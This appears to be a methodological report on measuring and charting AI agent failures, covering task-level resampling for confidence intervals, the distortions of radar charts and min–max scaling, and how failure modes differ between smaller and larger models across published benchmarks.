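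Real agents usually fall somewhere between this case and complete independence. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) measures where they fall with the intraclass correlation, the fraction of the variance that comes from differences between tasks rather than between attempts at the same task. With m runs per task, the equivalent number of independent runs is roughly the total divided by 1 + (m − 1) × the correlation. At a correlation of 0.5, the 200 runs are equivalent to about 67 independent ones. Miller shows that if task difficulty is spread evenly, two runs per task cut the variance of the average score by a third and four cut it by half. More runs per task can never cut it by more than two thirds, but adding tasks can keep reducing it.

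Resampling by task, also called a cluster bootstrap, builds this into the interval. For the 200-task test with five runs per model, it would work like this:

1. Draw 200 tasks at random from the original 200, putting each one back after drawing it. Some tasks will appear several times and others not at all.
2. For every task drawn, take all five runs of both models. This preserves the similarity between runs and the pairing between models.
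3. Recalculate the measure for each model, including its denominator, and take the difference.
4. Repeat this several thousand times, and use the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

Recalculating the denominator matters most for shares and stage failure rates, because the number of failed runs, or of runs reaching a stage, changes with each draw. Resampling whole groups of related trials can make the intervals much wider. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms*, which tests models in strategic games, they were a median of 4.1 times as wide as Wilson intervals that treated every trial as independent.

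Resampling needs a reasonable number of tasks to give reliable intervals. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) tested ordinary resampling on simulated pass-or-fail results. The resampled 95% intervals contained the true value 69% of the time with 15 items, 88% with 50 and 91% with 100, while Wilson intervals contained it about 95% of the time at all three sizes. Resampling also can't produce a failure that never occurred in the original runs, so a category with no observed failures always gets an interval from zero to zero. For rare categories, a cautious alternative is to count the tasks on which the failure occurred at least once and calculate a Wilson interval for that proportion.

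Sometimes tasks are related, and the researcher has to resample groups of related tasks. *ClinLens* has 126 tasks, but Zhu and colleagues generated them from 20 templates, with six or seven patients for each. In the ten combinations of model and scaffold that they analysed in detail, all the correct answers came from four templates. An interval that treats the tasks as independent would therefore be too narrow. Resampling whole templates would be safer, although the interval would still be rough with only 20 of them.

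## What can radar charts and frequency breakdowns show?

Readers usually see failure counts in a chart, which can exaggerate a small difference or hide how often a model fails even when every count is correct. Radar charts are especially prone to this because their shape depends partly on choices unrelated to the data.

### How a radar chart is built

As Scott Logic's *A critique of radar charts* (2011) describes, a radar chart has one axis for each variable, and the axes run outwards from a central point at equal angles. A dot on each axis marks the variable's value, and lines connect neighbouring dots to form a polygon, which designers often fill with colour. In a radar chart of failure profiles, each axis would be a failure category, such as malformed tool calls, and each model would have its own polygon.

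Radar charts of failure categories alone seem to be rare in research on agents. In *HACO*, Li and Du (2026) use a radar chart that combines reliability with other measures to compare ways of running a multi-agent system. These include their own method, which can give the same request to several agents at once in case one is slow or fails. On each of the chart's five axes, the worst of the compared methods gets 0 and the best gets 1. Li and Du flip the failure and cost axes so that farther out always means better.

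On a radar chart that plots failure rates without inverting them, points farther from the center are worse, so the largest polygon may belong to the weakest model. A reader used to performance charts could easily get this backwards. If the axes show failure shares instead, a point farther out means only that the category makes up more of the model's failures, which is neither better nor worse.

### The order of the axes changes the area

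Two neighbouring axes and the line between their dots form a triangle. Adding up the triangles gives the area of a polygon with n axes and values x₁ to xₙ:

area = ½ sin(2π/n) × (x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + … + xₙx₁)

The area of a radar chart's polygon depends on the order of the axes, because the calculation multiplies each value by its neighbours. Suppose a model has the values 1, 0.2, 1, 0.2, 1 and 0.2 on six axes. The products of neighbouring values add up to 1.2, and the polygon has an area of about 0.52. If the designer reorders the axes so that the same values run 1, 1, 1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, the products add up to 2.48 and the area doubles to about 1.07.

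A second model with 0.5 on every axis has an area of about 0.65 whatever the order of the axes, so it looks larger than the first model in one chart and smaller in the other. Feldman objects to filled radar charts for this reason in *Filled Radar Charts Should not be Used to Compare Social Indicators*. Some researchers have still used the area as an overall score. *More Issues with the Use of Radar Plots for Constructing Composite Indicators* replies to one such proposal, arguing that its author knew of the limitations but underestimated them.

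The "origami plot" removes the effect of axis order on area. *Beyond the Trade-off Curve* (2025), which compares methods of anonymising data, explains that the plot adds auxiliary axes so that each variable contributes to the area independently of its neighbours. If there is one auxiliary axis between each pair of neighbouring real axes, and all the auxiliary axes have the same fixed value, the area is proportional to the sum of the real values.

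Comparing the areas of radar-chart polygons doesn't help much with failure profiles. If every failed run has one label, each model's shares add up to 100%, so all the polygons have the same area. If the axes show rates instead, the area is proportional to the model's overall failure rate, which is easier to give as a number.

### Scaling each axis separately

When all the axes of a radar chart share one scale, rare failures are plotted close to the centre, where differences are hard to see. Designers can avoid this by dividing each value by the largest on its axis. But then failure rates of 1% and 2% become 0.5 and 1, and so do rates of 30% and 60%. The two gaps look identical, although the first is 1 run in 100 and the second is 30 in 100.

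Min–max scaling, which Li and Du use, goes further:

scaled value = (value − smallest value) / (largest value − smallest value)

The 200-task test from the previous section shows what this does to two models. The small model has the higher or equal failure rate at every stage, so both methods place it at 1 on all three axes:

| Stage | Small model's failure rate | Large model's failure rate | Large model, divided by largest | Large model, min–max |
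|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Tool use | 30% | 2% | 0.07 | 0 |
| Planning | 15% | 6% | 0.40 | 0 |
| Verification | 15% | 12% | 0.80 | 0 |

The large model fails at verification almost as often as the small model, but min–max scaling shrinks the large model's polygon to a point, as if it never failed.

Adding a model to the chart can also change the other models' plotted values. If a third model failed at verification in 30% of runs, min–max scaling would move the small model from 1 to 0.17 on that axis, although its failure rate was still 15%. Dividing by the largest value would move the small model from 1 to 0.5 and the large model from 0.8 to 0.4, but would preserve the ratio between them.

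The simplest solution is to give every axis the same fixed scale, starting at zero. Observable's *Avoid radar charts* notes that this also makes the charts easier to draw, because axes with separate scales are difficult to label. Rare failures will then be hard to see, but a table can list them.

### How accurately do people read radar charts?

Experiments suggest that circular layouts make values harder to read. Tandon, Abdul-Rahman and Borgo (2022), in *Measuring Effects of Spatial Visualization and Domain on Visualization Task Performance*, asked 90 people questions about bar charts with bars that were vertical, horizontal or arranged around a circle. Participants were 7.5 to 13.7 percentage points less accurate with the circular layouts and took about five to six seconds longer.

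These charts had bars rather than polygons, so the experiment tested only one feature of a radar chart. *Off the Radar* compared radar charts with two other circular designs. Participants performed worst with the radar chart and liked it least. Together, the two experiments give some reason to expect that ordinary bars would do better than radar polygons, though neither experiment compared them.

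The evidence for ordinary bars is older and more direct. In an experiment by Cleveland and McGill, people estimated the length of one bar as a percentage of another. *Du Bois Wrapped Bar Chart* (2020) reports that they were less accurate with stacked bars than with ordinary ones, and less accurate when the two bars were further apart. According to *The Risks of Ranking* (2022), ordinary bars have consistently produced smaller errors than stacked bars, pie charts and bubble charts. Dot plots, which mark each value with a dot, probably share this advantage because readers again compare positions along a common scale.

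Radar charts may be more useful for recognising similar profiles than for reading values. In *Evaluating Ordering Strategies of Star Glyph Axes* (Miller, Zhang and colleagues, 2019), 15 students sorted sets of 50 star glyphs, which are small radar charts, into groups. Each glyph had eight axes. When all eight were relevant to the grouping, the students typically took under three minutes, and their groups matched the true ones with a median score of 0.85 out of 1.

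The score fell to 0.55 when two of the eight axes contained only noise. With two noisy axes, placing dissimilar variables next to each other produced spikier shapes and raised the score from 0.52 to 0.58. The experiment didn't test bar charts, which might have worked just as well.

A radar chart is easiest to justify for a quick comparison of a few models, such as checking whether one model's failures are spread evenly while another's are concentrated in two categories. Nightingale's *The Stellar Chart* says that overlapping shapes sometimes reveal a clear difference but usually produce an unreadable chart. It suggests giving each model its own chart and placing the charts side by side, with the same categories and scale. Even then, the layout can suggest relationships that don't exist. Significance's *Off the radar* warns that with an even number of categories, readers may focus on contrasts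 between those opposite each other on the chart.

### Bars, dots and grids

Other charts suit different questions:

| Chart | Question it answers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Stacked bars or rings of shares | What kinds of failure make up each model's total? | How often each model fails |
| Grouped bars of rates | How often does each model fail in each way? | How precise the rates are |
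| Dot plot with intervals | How precise is each rate? | Whether the models fail on the same tasks |
| Task-by-model grid | Which tasks does each model fail on? | The overall rates, unless the reader counts cells |

Charts that show shares of failures are easy to misread because every bar or ring is the same size, however often the model fails. *BabelArena* (2026), a test of agents in several languages, draws each model's ring from 320 of that model's failed runs, so a model that fails 20% of the time would get as large a ring as one that fails 60% of the time. In *CocoaBench* (2026), each model's ring represents between 96 and 139 failed runs in the same scaffold. Writing each model's overall failure rate beside its ring would prevent most misunderstandings.

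Stacked bars of shares also work only if each failure has one label or the chart counts labels instead of runs. *STAGE-Claw* (2026) allows several labels per run and finds tool failures in 95.4% of failed runs, invalid formats in 75.0% and verification failures in 59.2%. The percentages for all seven categories add up to about 445%, so a failed run had about four and a half labels on average. Separate bars can show these percentages, but stacking them would make them look like parts of a whole.

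A chart can also leave out most of the failures. *OmicsBench* (2026), which tests agents on biological data, identifies 12 failure modes by grouping descriptions of failed attempts. These modes cover only 42% of the failed attempts, and most of the others were too unusual to form a group. The chart shows each mode's share of the classified attempts only. If the same 42% applied to a given model, a mode with 20% of that model's bar would account for only about 8% of its failed attempts. A segment for unclassified attempts would show how much is left out.

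Grouped bars of rates are useful for readers who want to know what a user will encounter, but the chart has to state which runs it counts. *Agent-Diff* (2026), which tests agents on business software, calculates the percentage of all runs that contain each type of error. Llama 4 Scout made reasoning errors in 86.5% of its runs, while DeepSeek V3.2 hallucinated in 12.3%. An agent can recover from an error, so some of these runs may have succeeded.

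*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* uses grouped bars to separate the effects of models from those of scaffolds. For each of seven failure modes, six bars show three models, each run in its own developer's scaffold and in a shared one called Terminus-2. The bars cover 6,028 runs on hard tasks, or about 1,000 each if evenly divided. Sampling error would then be at most about ±3 percentage points if the runs were independent. Labeling errors are probably a bigger problem, since the model judge's agreement with the human reference labels had a kappa of only 0.51.

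A dot plot shows each rate as a dot and its confidence interval as a line. For verification in the 200-task test, the small model's dot would be at 15% with a line from 11% to 21%, and the large model's would be at 12% with a line from 8% to 17%. Readers would see that the lines overlap and know not to make much of the gap. For tool use, the lines would be far apart, with one running from 24% to 37% and the other from 1% to 5%. Two rates can still differ when their lines overlap, so a study mainly about the difference between two models should plot that difference with its own interval.

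A task-by-model grid has a row for each model and a column for each task, with a mark wherever a model failed. Two models that each fail 40 of 100 tasks have identical bars in a chart of failure counts, but a grid would show whether they failed the same tasks. Colours can represent failure modes if each run has a single label. Readers need software to explore large grids. Stanford AIMS Lab's *MAST* page displays MAST data covering 1,242 traces as a grid with nine rows, one for each combination of framework and model. Readers have to click on a cell to see its details.

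The order of categories can affect how people read any of these charts. *The Arrangement of Marks Impacts Afforded Messages* (2023) studied how the order, grouping, spacing and colour of bars influence the message readers take away. Reordering the axes of a radar chart also changes the area of the plotted shape, whereas reordering bars doesn't change their lengths.

### Why a common failure may not be a cause

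A frequency chart can split one cause across several bars. *Three Roles, One Model* (2026) classified 163 failed tasks from a small model that operated simulated apps. Login problems made up 28.2% of the failures, and wrong parameters in tool calls made up 17.8%. But the traces showed that these problems were often part of the same chain of events. The model called a tool without reading its documentation, used the wrong parameter names and received an error, and further failures followed. A developer who saw only the chart might try to fix logins and parameters separately, when a rule to read the documentation first could help with both. *From Anomalies to Failures* (2026) found the same pattern in long traces, where many errors stemmed from fewer root causes.

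One tall bar can also combine failures with many different causes. *ProbeAgent* (2026) compared a fixed set of categories with narrower groups based on what the agent did or failed to do. The category "incomplete" contained 264 failures, which belonged to 163 different groups. The largest group in the comparison had only 11 failures, so no single fix is likely to eliminate most of the "incomplete" failures.

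Some behaviour is common in failed runs because it is common in all runs. *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) applied MAST to 310 traces of agents investigating faults in computer systems, and found repeated steps in over 90% of Kimi K2's successful runs. Repeating a step is often useful, for example when an agent checks whether a system has recovered. A chart of failed runs alone could make repetition look like a leading cause of failure.

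Comparing failed runs with successful ones is better, but it still doesn't show what caused the failures. Incorrect verification was much more common in Gemini 3 Flash's failed runs than in its successful ones. But a hard task could cause both a poor check and a wrong answer, in which case a better check might not have saved the run. Sebin and colleagues call incorrect verification "fatal" in one part of the article and list it as recoverable in another.

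The cause of a failure may also lie outside the model. *UniACE* moved AgentBench's database tasks to a scaffold with structured tool calls, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's score rose from 36.7% to 63.3%. The traces suggest that the score rose mostly because the software could parse more of the model's replies. A chart of the original results would have included those parsing failures among the model's failures.

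*GuardianAgentBench* (2026), by contrast, argues that failure profiles are a property of the model, because each model's distribution of failures varied by less than two to three percentage points across three frameworks. This finding is compatible with the *UniACE* result if the three frameworks handled tool calls similarly, while the change in *UniACE* removed a specific obstacle. Charts that compare the same model in several scaffolds, like those in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, let readers see which failures change with the scaffold.

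## Which failures do smaller and larger models show on the same tasks?

In studies that ran several models on the same tasks, small models more often repeated themselves or wrote tool calls that the software couldn't read. But the studies only partly support the common expectation that small models fail because they can't operate their tools and large ones because they reach the wrong answer. In one large comparison, the strongest model had the most trouble with tools, and in another, two models of about 70 billion parameters behaved in opposite ways. Many of the strongest models have no published size, so most studies compare a model of known size with stronger ones that may or may not be larger.

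### Tool errors on programming tasks

*SWE-Bench Pro* compared the failures of six models on 731 programming tasks, all in the SWE-agent scaffold. Qwen3 32B, with 32 billion parameters, is the only one of known size. Each run had a limit of 50 turns and $2. GPT-5 read the last 20 turns of every failed run, including its own, and chose one category. The paper gives counts of these labels, between 533 and 789 per model. Multiplying each category's share by the model's overall failure rate gives approximate rates over all tasks:

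| Model | Solved | Tool use | Wrong solution | Syntax error | Context exhausted | Stuck in a loop | Wrong file |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 25.9% | 52% | 8% | 6% | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 14% | 29% | 18% | 6% | 1% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.6% | 4% | 9% | 3% | 26% | 16% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.5% | 34% | 16% | 26% | 6% | 1% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 4.9% | 27% | 31% | 25% | 0% | 0% | 8% |
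| Qwen3 32B | 3.4% | 40% | 11% | 22% | 1% | 10% | 9% |

As expected, Qwen failed through tool use far more often than the two Claude models. Opus more often submitted a wrong solution, and Sonnet more often ran out of context. But GPT-5, which solved the most tasks, had the highest rate of tool-use failures. These failures make up 70% of GPT-5's labels and 42% of Qwen's, although the paper's discussion describes Qwen as the model with the highest tool error rate. Wrong solutions don't distinguish the strong models either, since GPT-4o had slightly more of them than Opus.

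Editing the wrong file is a small failure category, but it follows model strength most closely. Qwen and GPT-4o did it on 8–9% of tasks, and the four stronger models on 1–3%.

The spending limit probably shaped these profiles. Sonnet 4 solved 42.7% of the tasks and GPT-5 solved 41.8% in the paper's main results, for which it mentions no cost limit. If the limit explains the difference between Sonnet's result there and its result in the table, about 30% of its failures in the table would have been successes with a larger budget. A dollar limit also tends to affect expensive models more than a 32-billion-parameter one. The category "other", which includes runs that went over their limits, accounts for 28% of Sonnet's labels.

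The rates above are rough, because GPT-4o has 789 labelled failures on 731 tasks and Opus has 689, though its score implies about 565. The paper supports its judge by citing the 87% agreement in *SWE-agent*, but that figure comes from only 15 hand-labelled runs, so its 95% confidence interval is about 62% to 96%.

### Terminal tasks: similar failures, different amounts

On command-line tasks, small and large models seem to have the same main problems. *Blind Spots* (2026) compared small models with frontier models, using a taxonomy by Merrill et al. and GPT-5 as the judge. Several of the taxonomy's categories closely resemble MAST's. Repeating steps, disobeying the task specification and weak verification were among the most frequent failures for every model. All three appeared in a substantially larger share of failed runs for the small models than for GLM-5.2, a frontier model. Not knowing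 when to stop was about equally common in both groups.

All three shares can be higher for one model because a run can have several labels. If the small models also failed more tasks overall, the gap in failure rates is wider than the gap in shares.

The result for weak verification seems to conflict with *CLI-Universe*, where weak verification was the largest category of failure for Opus. The labelling rules may explain this. *CLI-Universe* gave each failed run one main label, so if a small model got stuck and also failed to check its work, the run might count only as getting stuck. A rule that allowed both labels would also record the missing check.

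*Failure as a Process* has more reliable labels but no small models. It analysed 1,184 failed runs on 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench, using seven frontier models in three scaffolds. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and two people reviewed every failed run, with kappas between 0.78 and 0.94. The taxonomy sorts decisive errors by cause:

- **Epistemic (57.9%):** the agent had the information it needed but ignored, forgot or misread it.
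- **Competence (32.8%):** the agent lacked the knowledge or ability.
- **Environment (9.4%):** something outside the agent blocked it. This group also includes the few errors that fit nowhere else.

In one epistemic error, an agent tried to create a folder with `sudo`, which runs commands with administrator rights. The terminal returned a "not installed" error for `sudo`, but the agent concluded that it lacked permission and created the folder in the wrong place.

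The published shares and pass rates also give the percentage of all runs that failed through epistemic errors. Here are four of the seven models:

| Scaffold | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen3 Coder 480B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MiniSWE | 32% | 42% | 46% | 43% |
| OpenHands | 28% | 37% | 43% | 30% |
| Terminus2 | 38% | 48% | 35% | 36% |

Gemini had the highest rate of the seven models in the first two scaffolds and the second lowest in Terminus2. Each rate is based on at most 89 runs, so it is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way. Even so, a small and a large model might well compare differently from one scaffold to another.

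### Roig's argument that size is not enough

Roig (2025) argues in *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* that model size alone doesn't predict how robust an agent is. The study covers three open models on ten kinds of office task, with 30 runs per model on each kind. Roig read all 900 traces by hand, after finding that analyses by language models were plausible but not always correct. The paper gives no measure of agreement between readers.

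Roig describes Granite 4 Small as a dense model, but IBM, which makes it, lists it as a mixture-of-experts model with 9 billion active parameters. Successes out of 30 were:

| Task | Granite 4 Small (32B, 9B active) | Llama 4 Maverick (400B, 17B active) | DeepSeek V3.1 (671B, 37B active) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Create two files in a folder | 29 | 30 | 30 |
| Create a tree of folders and files | 29 | 29 | 30 |
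| Copy two lines from a long file | 24 | 29 | 27 |
| Copy seven lines from a longer file | 24 | 24 | 30 |
| Analyse one data file | 0 | 22 | 30 |
| Answer six questions from four data files | 1 | 2 | 20 |
| Find and analyse the one relevant data file | 2 | 21 | 30 |
| Answer one question from a database | 13 | 28 | 30 |
| Answer six questions from a database | 5 | 13 | 14 |
| Answer one question despite irrelevant tables | 19 | 19 | 20 |
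| **Total out of 300** | **146** | **217** | **261** |

Roig identifies four recurring failure patterns:

- **Acting before looking.** Granite almost always guessed the names of database tables and columns instead of checking them. Maverick also guessed but sometimes recovered, and DeepSeek guessed much less often.
- **Replacing missing information.** Some tasks asked about a company that was not in the database, so the right answer was 0. Maverick and DeepSeek sometimes chose a company with a similar name and reported its figures instead.
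- **Using irrelevant data.** In the last task, all three models sometimes multiplied the order amount by a price from a table they didn't need, although the order amount was already the revenue. This mistake caused all ten of DeepSeek's failures there.
- **Breaking down under load.** Granite once left a closing brace out of a tool call and failed to correct it in 19 more attempts. Maverick sometimes produced endless repeated text, which happened in 14 of its 28 failures on the task with four data files.

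The failures don't consistently track model size. Irrelevant tables harmed all three models about equally, but only the two larger ones replaced missing companies. Granite's most distinctive failure was estimating totals from reading a data file instead of running a program, which is why it never succeeded on the simplest data-file task.

The totals in the full table rise with both total and active parameters, although Roig correctly argues that Maverick, with over 12 times as many parameters as Granite, did hardly better on the task with four data files. Between Granite and Maverick, and between Maverick and DeepSeek, the larger model did at least as well in 19 of 20 comparisons. This isn't strong evidence that size helps, because the models also differ in developer, training and release date, and three models would line up in order of size by chance one time in six.

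DeepSeek V3, a fourth model whose traces Roig didn't analyse, provides a better argument. It has the same architecture as V3.1 but received different training after the initial stage. On the full benchmark of 19 tasks, V3 scored 59.4%, close to Granite's 58.5%, while V3.1 scored 92.2%. The 33-point gap between two models of the same size shows that training can make a large difference. It doesn't show that size has no effect, or which failures the new training removed. Roig credits reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, but also acknowledges that such attributions can't be made when training methods are secret.

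Some of the small model's failures were also easy to prevent. Granite succeeded in 13 of 30 runs on the single database question, and in all 30 when the task included an instruction to look at the database's structure first. It could evidently do the task but didn't start the right way.

### Missing, malformed and ignored tool calls

Tests of individual tool calls include more small models. Soni (2026), in *ToolFailBench*, gave 19 models 750 questions that required a tool and 250 that didn't. For the first group, the tool returned a value that contradicted what a model might remember, so the answer revealed whether the model had used the result. A set of fixed rules and two model judges labelled each response by majority vote, with a three-way kappa of 0.69. The figures are failure rates, so they need no conversion:

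| Model | Needed call not made | Result ignored | Unneeded call made |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28.5% | 5.1% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.6% | 30.4% | 98.4% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 26.5% | 2.8% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24.2% | 11.2% | 77.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 18.6% | 2.0% | 0% |
| Grok 4.3 (size unpublished) | 11.8% | 1.7% | 0.8% |

The two small Qwen models omitted needed tool calls more often than any other model in the main comparison. Llama 3.1 8B instead called a tool on almost every question that didn't need one. When it made a needed call, it ignored the result 38% of the time, compared with 7% for Qwen2.5 7B.

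Unneeded tool calls don't depend on model size alone. Llama 3.1 70B called a tool on over three quarters of the questions that required none, while Qwen2.5 72B never did. Soni attributes the difference to the model family and its training.

The main comparison probably makes small models look better than they are. Soni tested six models with fewer than 10 billion parameters and left three out of the ranking. Two made no valid tool calls on the questions that needed one, though in one case the software that reads the calls may have been part of the problem. The third produced unreadable output because of a formatting fault in the setup. Excluding a model is reasonable when the setup is at fault, but a model that really can't call tools has the most serious failure in the taxonomy.

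Small models also have trouble producing valid tool calls. *When Agents Fail to Act* (2026) examined 200 failures from Qwen2.5 3B, Qwen2.5 7B and Functionary-Small. In some, the agent answered in ordinary text without calling a tool. In others, it wrote a call with broken syntax or invented parameters. These two types made up about 55% and 45% of Functionary-Small's failures, respectively.

*GuardianAgentBench*, however, associates omitted calls with stronger models. Omissions caused 55–57% of the failures of GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-OSS-120B, while weaker models more often made wrong calls. The paper interprets this as a change in the character of failure. But the omission share of failures can rise just because wrong calls become rarer. Soni's rates suggest that stronger models omit calls less often, although those tasks had a single turn and those in *GuardianAgentBench* could have several.

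Some call errors occur in models of every size. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) lists error types for models ordered by parameter count, and most of the models regularly produced wrong values and values of the wrong type. A comparison on easy tasks alone might find no difference between small and large models. *AgentFloor* (2026) arranges tool tasks in tiers, and a model with fewer than 5 billion parameters could handle the three easiest with no measurable loss of accuracy.

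### Getting stuck

Repetition is one of the most consistent problems of small models. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that models with up to 1.7 billion parameters tend to repeat a tool call they have just seen fail. The tendency varied consistently with size among these models, but the study can't show whether the pattern continues in larger ones. Its main measurements come from an artificial environment that the researchers built.

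Agents with tens of billions of parameters also get stuck. In *SWE-smith* (2025), a 32-billion-parameter coding agent tended to page through a file repeatedly instead of searching it. Long repetitive stretches were strongly associated with failure, largely because the agent continued until it reached its limit on cost or turns. But on tasks that both it and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved, the agent took about as many steps as Claude, with an average of 24.8 compared with 25.6.

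*WorldBench* found the same pattern across a wider range of models. Weaker models had a larger share of failures from hitting the step limit, and this was the most common failure for the smallest models. Weaker models also wrote more malformed actions. Stronger models most often failed by producing a wrong output, but unwanted changes to other data were also a substantial problem for all of them.

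A strong model can get stuck too. In *SWE-Bench Pro*, Claude Sonnet 4 got stuck in a loop on about 16% of tasks, compared with about 10% for Qwen3 32B. In most of its loops, Sonnet kept reading files without starting on a solution. Maverick is another exception, since it produced endless text more often in Roig's study than Granite, a far smaller model.

### Websites and desktops

When agents operate a computer through its screen, the smallest models sometimes fail so early that a chart of failure modes hardly includes them. *MyPCBench* (2026) tested six models on 184 tasks, with a screen-control tool and a command line. Qwen3.5 9B couldn't keep to the format for using the two tools together and scored zero on 164 tasks. Most of its runs broke down before they contained anything the failure categories could describe.

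In the examples reviewed in *WebArena-Pro* (2026), a test of eight models on web tasks, both of Google's open Gemma models gave premature or empty final answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which failed least often, left out required files or chose the wrong item. These are illustrative cases without counts, so they don't show how often each model failed in these ways.

*DSAgentBench* (2026) reports a larger contrast, based on an inspection of 604 runs from closed models and 150 from open ones. Open models failed through grounding errors in 97–98% of the inspected cases, misjudging what was on the screen or where to act. GPT-4o also failed mainly in this way, but GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a mixture of terminal, coding and reasoning failures.

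The closed models received screenshots and an accessibility tree, which lists the buttons, fields and other elements as text. The open models received only screenshots, so they had to identify those elements from pixels. Because the inputs differed, the comparison can't show how much of the difference in results comes from the models themselves.

*OmniStepBench* has a similar problem with its counts, because weaker models contributed more of the failed runs and so could have more cases in every category. Grok 4.5 classified 333 failed runs on 30 tasks. The largest category, problems with planning a long task and delivering the required file in time, had 90 cases, 62 of them from open models that the researchers ran locally.

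In *EgoUseBench* (2026), the failure profiles don't divide by model size. Agents had to find items on websites from a user's descriptions and first-person images, and the request could change along the way. GPT-6 Luna labelled 604 failed runs from four models, and a person decided the unclear cases. Qwen3.5 27B and a Kimi model most often failed by matching the description to the wrong item, which accounted for 50.0% of their failures in the online setting. A DeepSeek model and one called Terra more often pursued a target that was still unclear or that the user had since changed, which accounted for 45.7% of their failures in the same setting. Kimi's recent flagship models have over a trillion parameters, so the first pair probably includes both a small model and a very large one.

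### Wrong answers after a sound plan

*MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) makes the clearest case that the kind of failure changes with model size. It tested 12 models on 258 tasks that required reading images and calling tools, such as adding an event shown on a poster to a calendar. All the models used the same scaffold and called the tools by writing code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged each run on five criteria, and the combination of failed criteria determined the failure category.

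A "task failure" means the agent couldn't complete the main action, and a "factual error" means it completed the action with wrong information, usually because it misread an image. Task failures made up 51% of failures for Qwen 3.5 4B but 30% for the 27-billion-parameter version. The share of factual errors rose to 51% in the larger model. Ma and colleagues conclude that small models fail at deciding what to do, while larger ones fail at visual perception.

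The published success scores make it possible to convert these shares to rates. The last column gives a stage failure rate, the fraction of runs without a task failure that still failed in some other way:

| Model | Failed runs | Task failure rate | Factual error rate | Failed after completing the main action |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 228 | 45% | at most 43% | 79% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 168 | 20% | 33% | 57% |
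| Qwen 3.5 397B (17B active) | 167 | 21% | 33% | 56% |
| Kimi 2.6 (over 1 trillion) | 151 | 20% | 29% | 48% |
| GPT-5.4 | 151 | 14% | 29% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 132 | 12% | 27% | 44% |

Task failures become much rarer after the smallest model, and the strongest models don't misread images more often than the others. Factual errors made up a larger share of failures for Opus than for any other model, but Opus made them at the lowest rate. The 4-billion-parameter model's planning failures kept many runs from getting far enough to reveal other problems. It also did poorly on the later parts of the task, since about four fifths of the runs in which it completed the main action still failed.

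The judge's verdicts on whether a run succeeded matched the majority verdict of three human experts on 86 of 100 traces, but this comparison doesn't test the failure categories. Ma and colleagues also note that they inferred the role of vision from the judge's criteria and did not test it by removing the images.

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) found a similar difference in planning between two older models, neither of which has a published size. A model judge classified 1,995 failures and attributed 64.9% of GPT-4o mini's to planning, compared with 46.5% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. The share also depended heavily on the type of task. Planning errors accounted for over 72% of both models' failures on web tasks and 94.9% of failures on tasks in simulated physical settings, so a different mix of tasks could change each model's profile considerably.

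### Which patterns recur?

Repetition and errors in the format of tool calls are the most widely reported weaknesses of smaller models. The studies disagree about missing calls and weak verification, at least partly because some report shares, while others report rates or allow several labels.

| Pattern | Support | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller models repeat actions or reach step limits | Several studies: *Blind Spots*, *WorldBench*, *SWE-smith* | Claude Sonnet 4 looped more often than Qwen3 32B |
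| Smaller models write malformed calls | Several studies: *MyPCBench*, *When Agents Fail to Act*, Roig | GPT-5 had the most tool-use failures in *SWE-Bench Pro* |
| Wrong results make up a larger share of stronger models' failures | Two studies: *WorldBench*, Ma and colleagues | The rate of factual errors did not rise in the second study |
| Smaller models omit needed calls | Mixed: Soni supports it | *GuardianAgentBench* found a larger share in stronger models |
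| Smaller models check their work less | Mixed: *Blind Spots* supports it | Weak verification was Opus's largest category in *CLI-Universe* |
| Weaker models edit the wrong file | *SWE-Bench Pro* only | Only one of the models has a known size |
| Models call tools when none is needed | Soni only | It affected Llama 3.1 at both 8 and 70 billion parameters |
| Larger models replace missing information | Roig only | Three models, with no measure of agreement |
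| Irrelevant tables mislead models of all sizes | Roig only | One database task |
| Gemma models finish too early or with empty answers | *WebArena-Pro* only | Examples without counts |

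## How much of the difference is due to parameter count?

Parameter count clearly affects how often agents fail. In *AgentCE-Bench* (2026), a test with adjustable task length and difficulty, the dense models in Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family scored from 0.6% with 0.8 billion parameters to 74.7% with 27 billion. It is much harder to say how much of the gap between two particular models comes from size, because small and large models usually differ in other ways too. Some failures that look typical of small models also become rare when developers change only the training or the scaffold.

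### What else differs between a small and a large model?

Suppose a model with 7 billion parameters writes malformed tool calls in 20% of its runs, and another developer's model with 70 billion does so in 2%. Any of these differences could help explain the gap:

| Difference | How it could matter |
|---|---|
| Training data | One model learned from many more examples of tool calls |
| Post-training (later training in following instructions and using tools) | One developer rewarded successful tool use |
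| Distillation (training a small model on a larger one's outputs) | The small model copies the form of a good call, but not the judgement of when to make one |
| Reasoning length | One model works out the arguments before it writes the call |
| Context window | The tool's documentation no longer fits in one model's input late in a run |
| Fit with the scaffold | The scaffold expects a format that only one developer used in training |

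In Roig's study, two versions of DeepSeek V3 with the same parameter count but different post-training scored 33 points apart.

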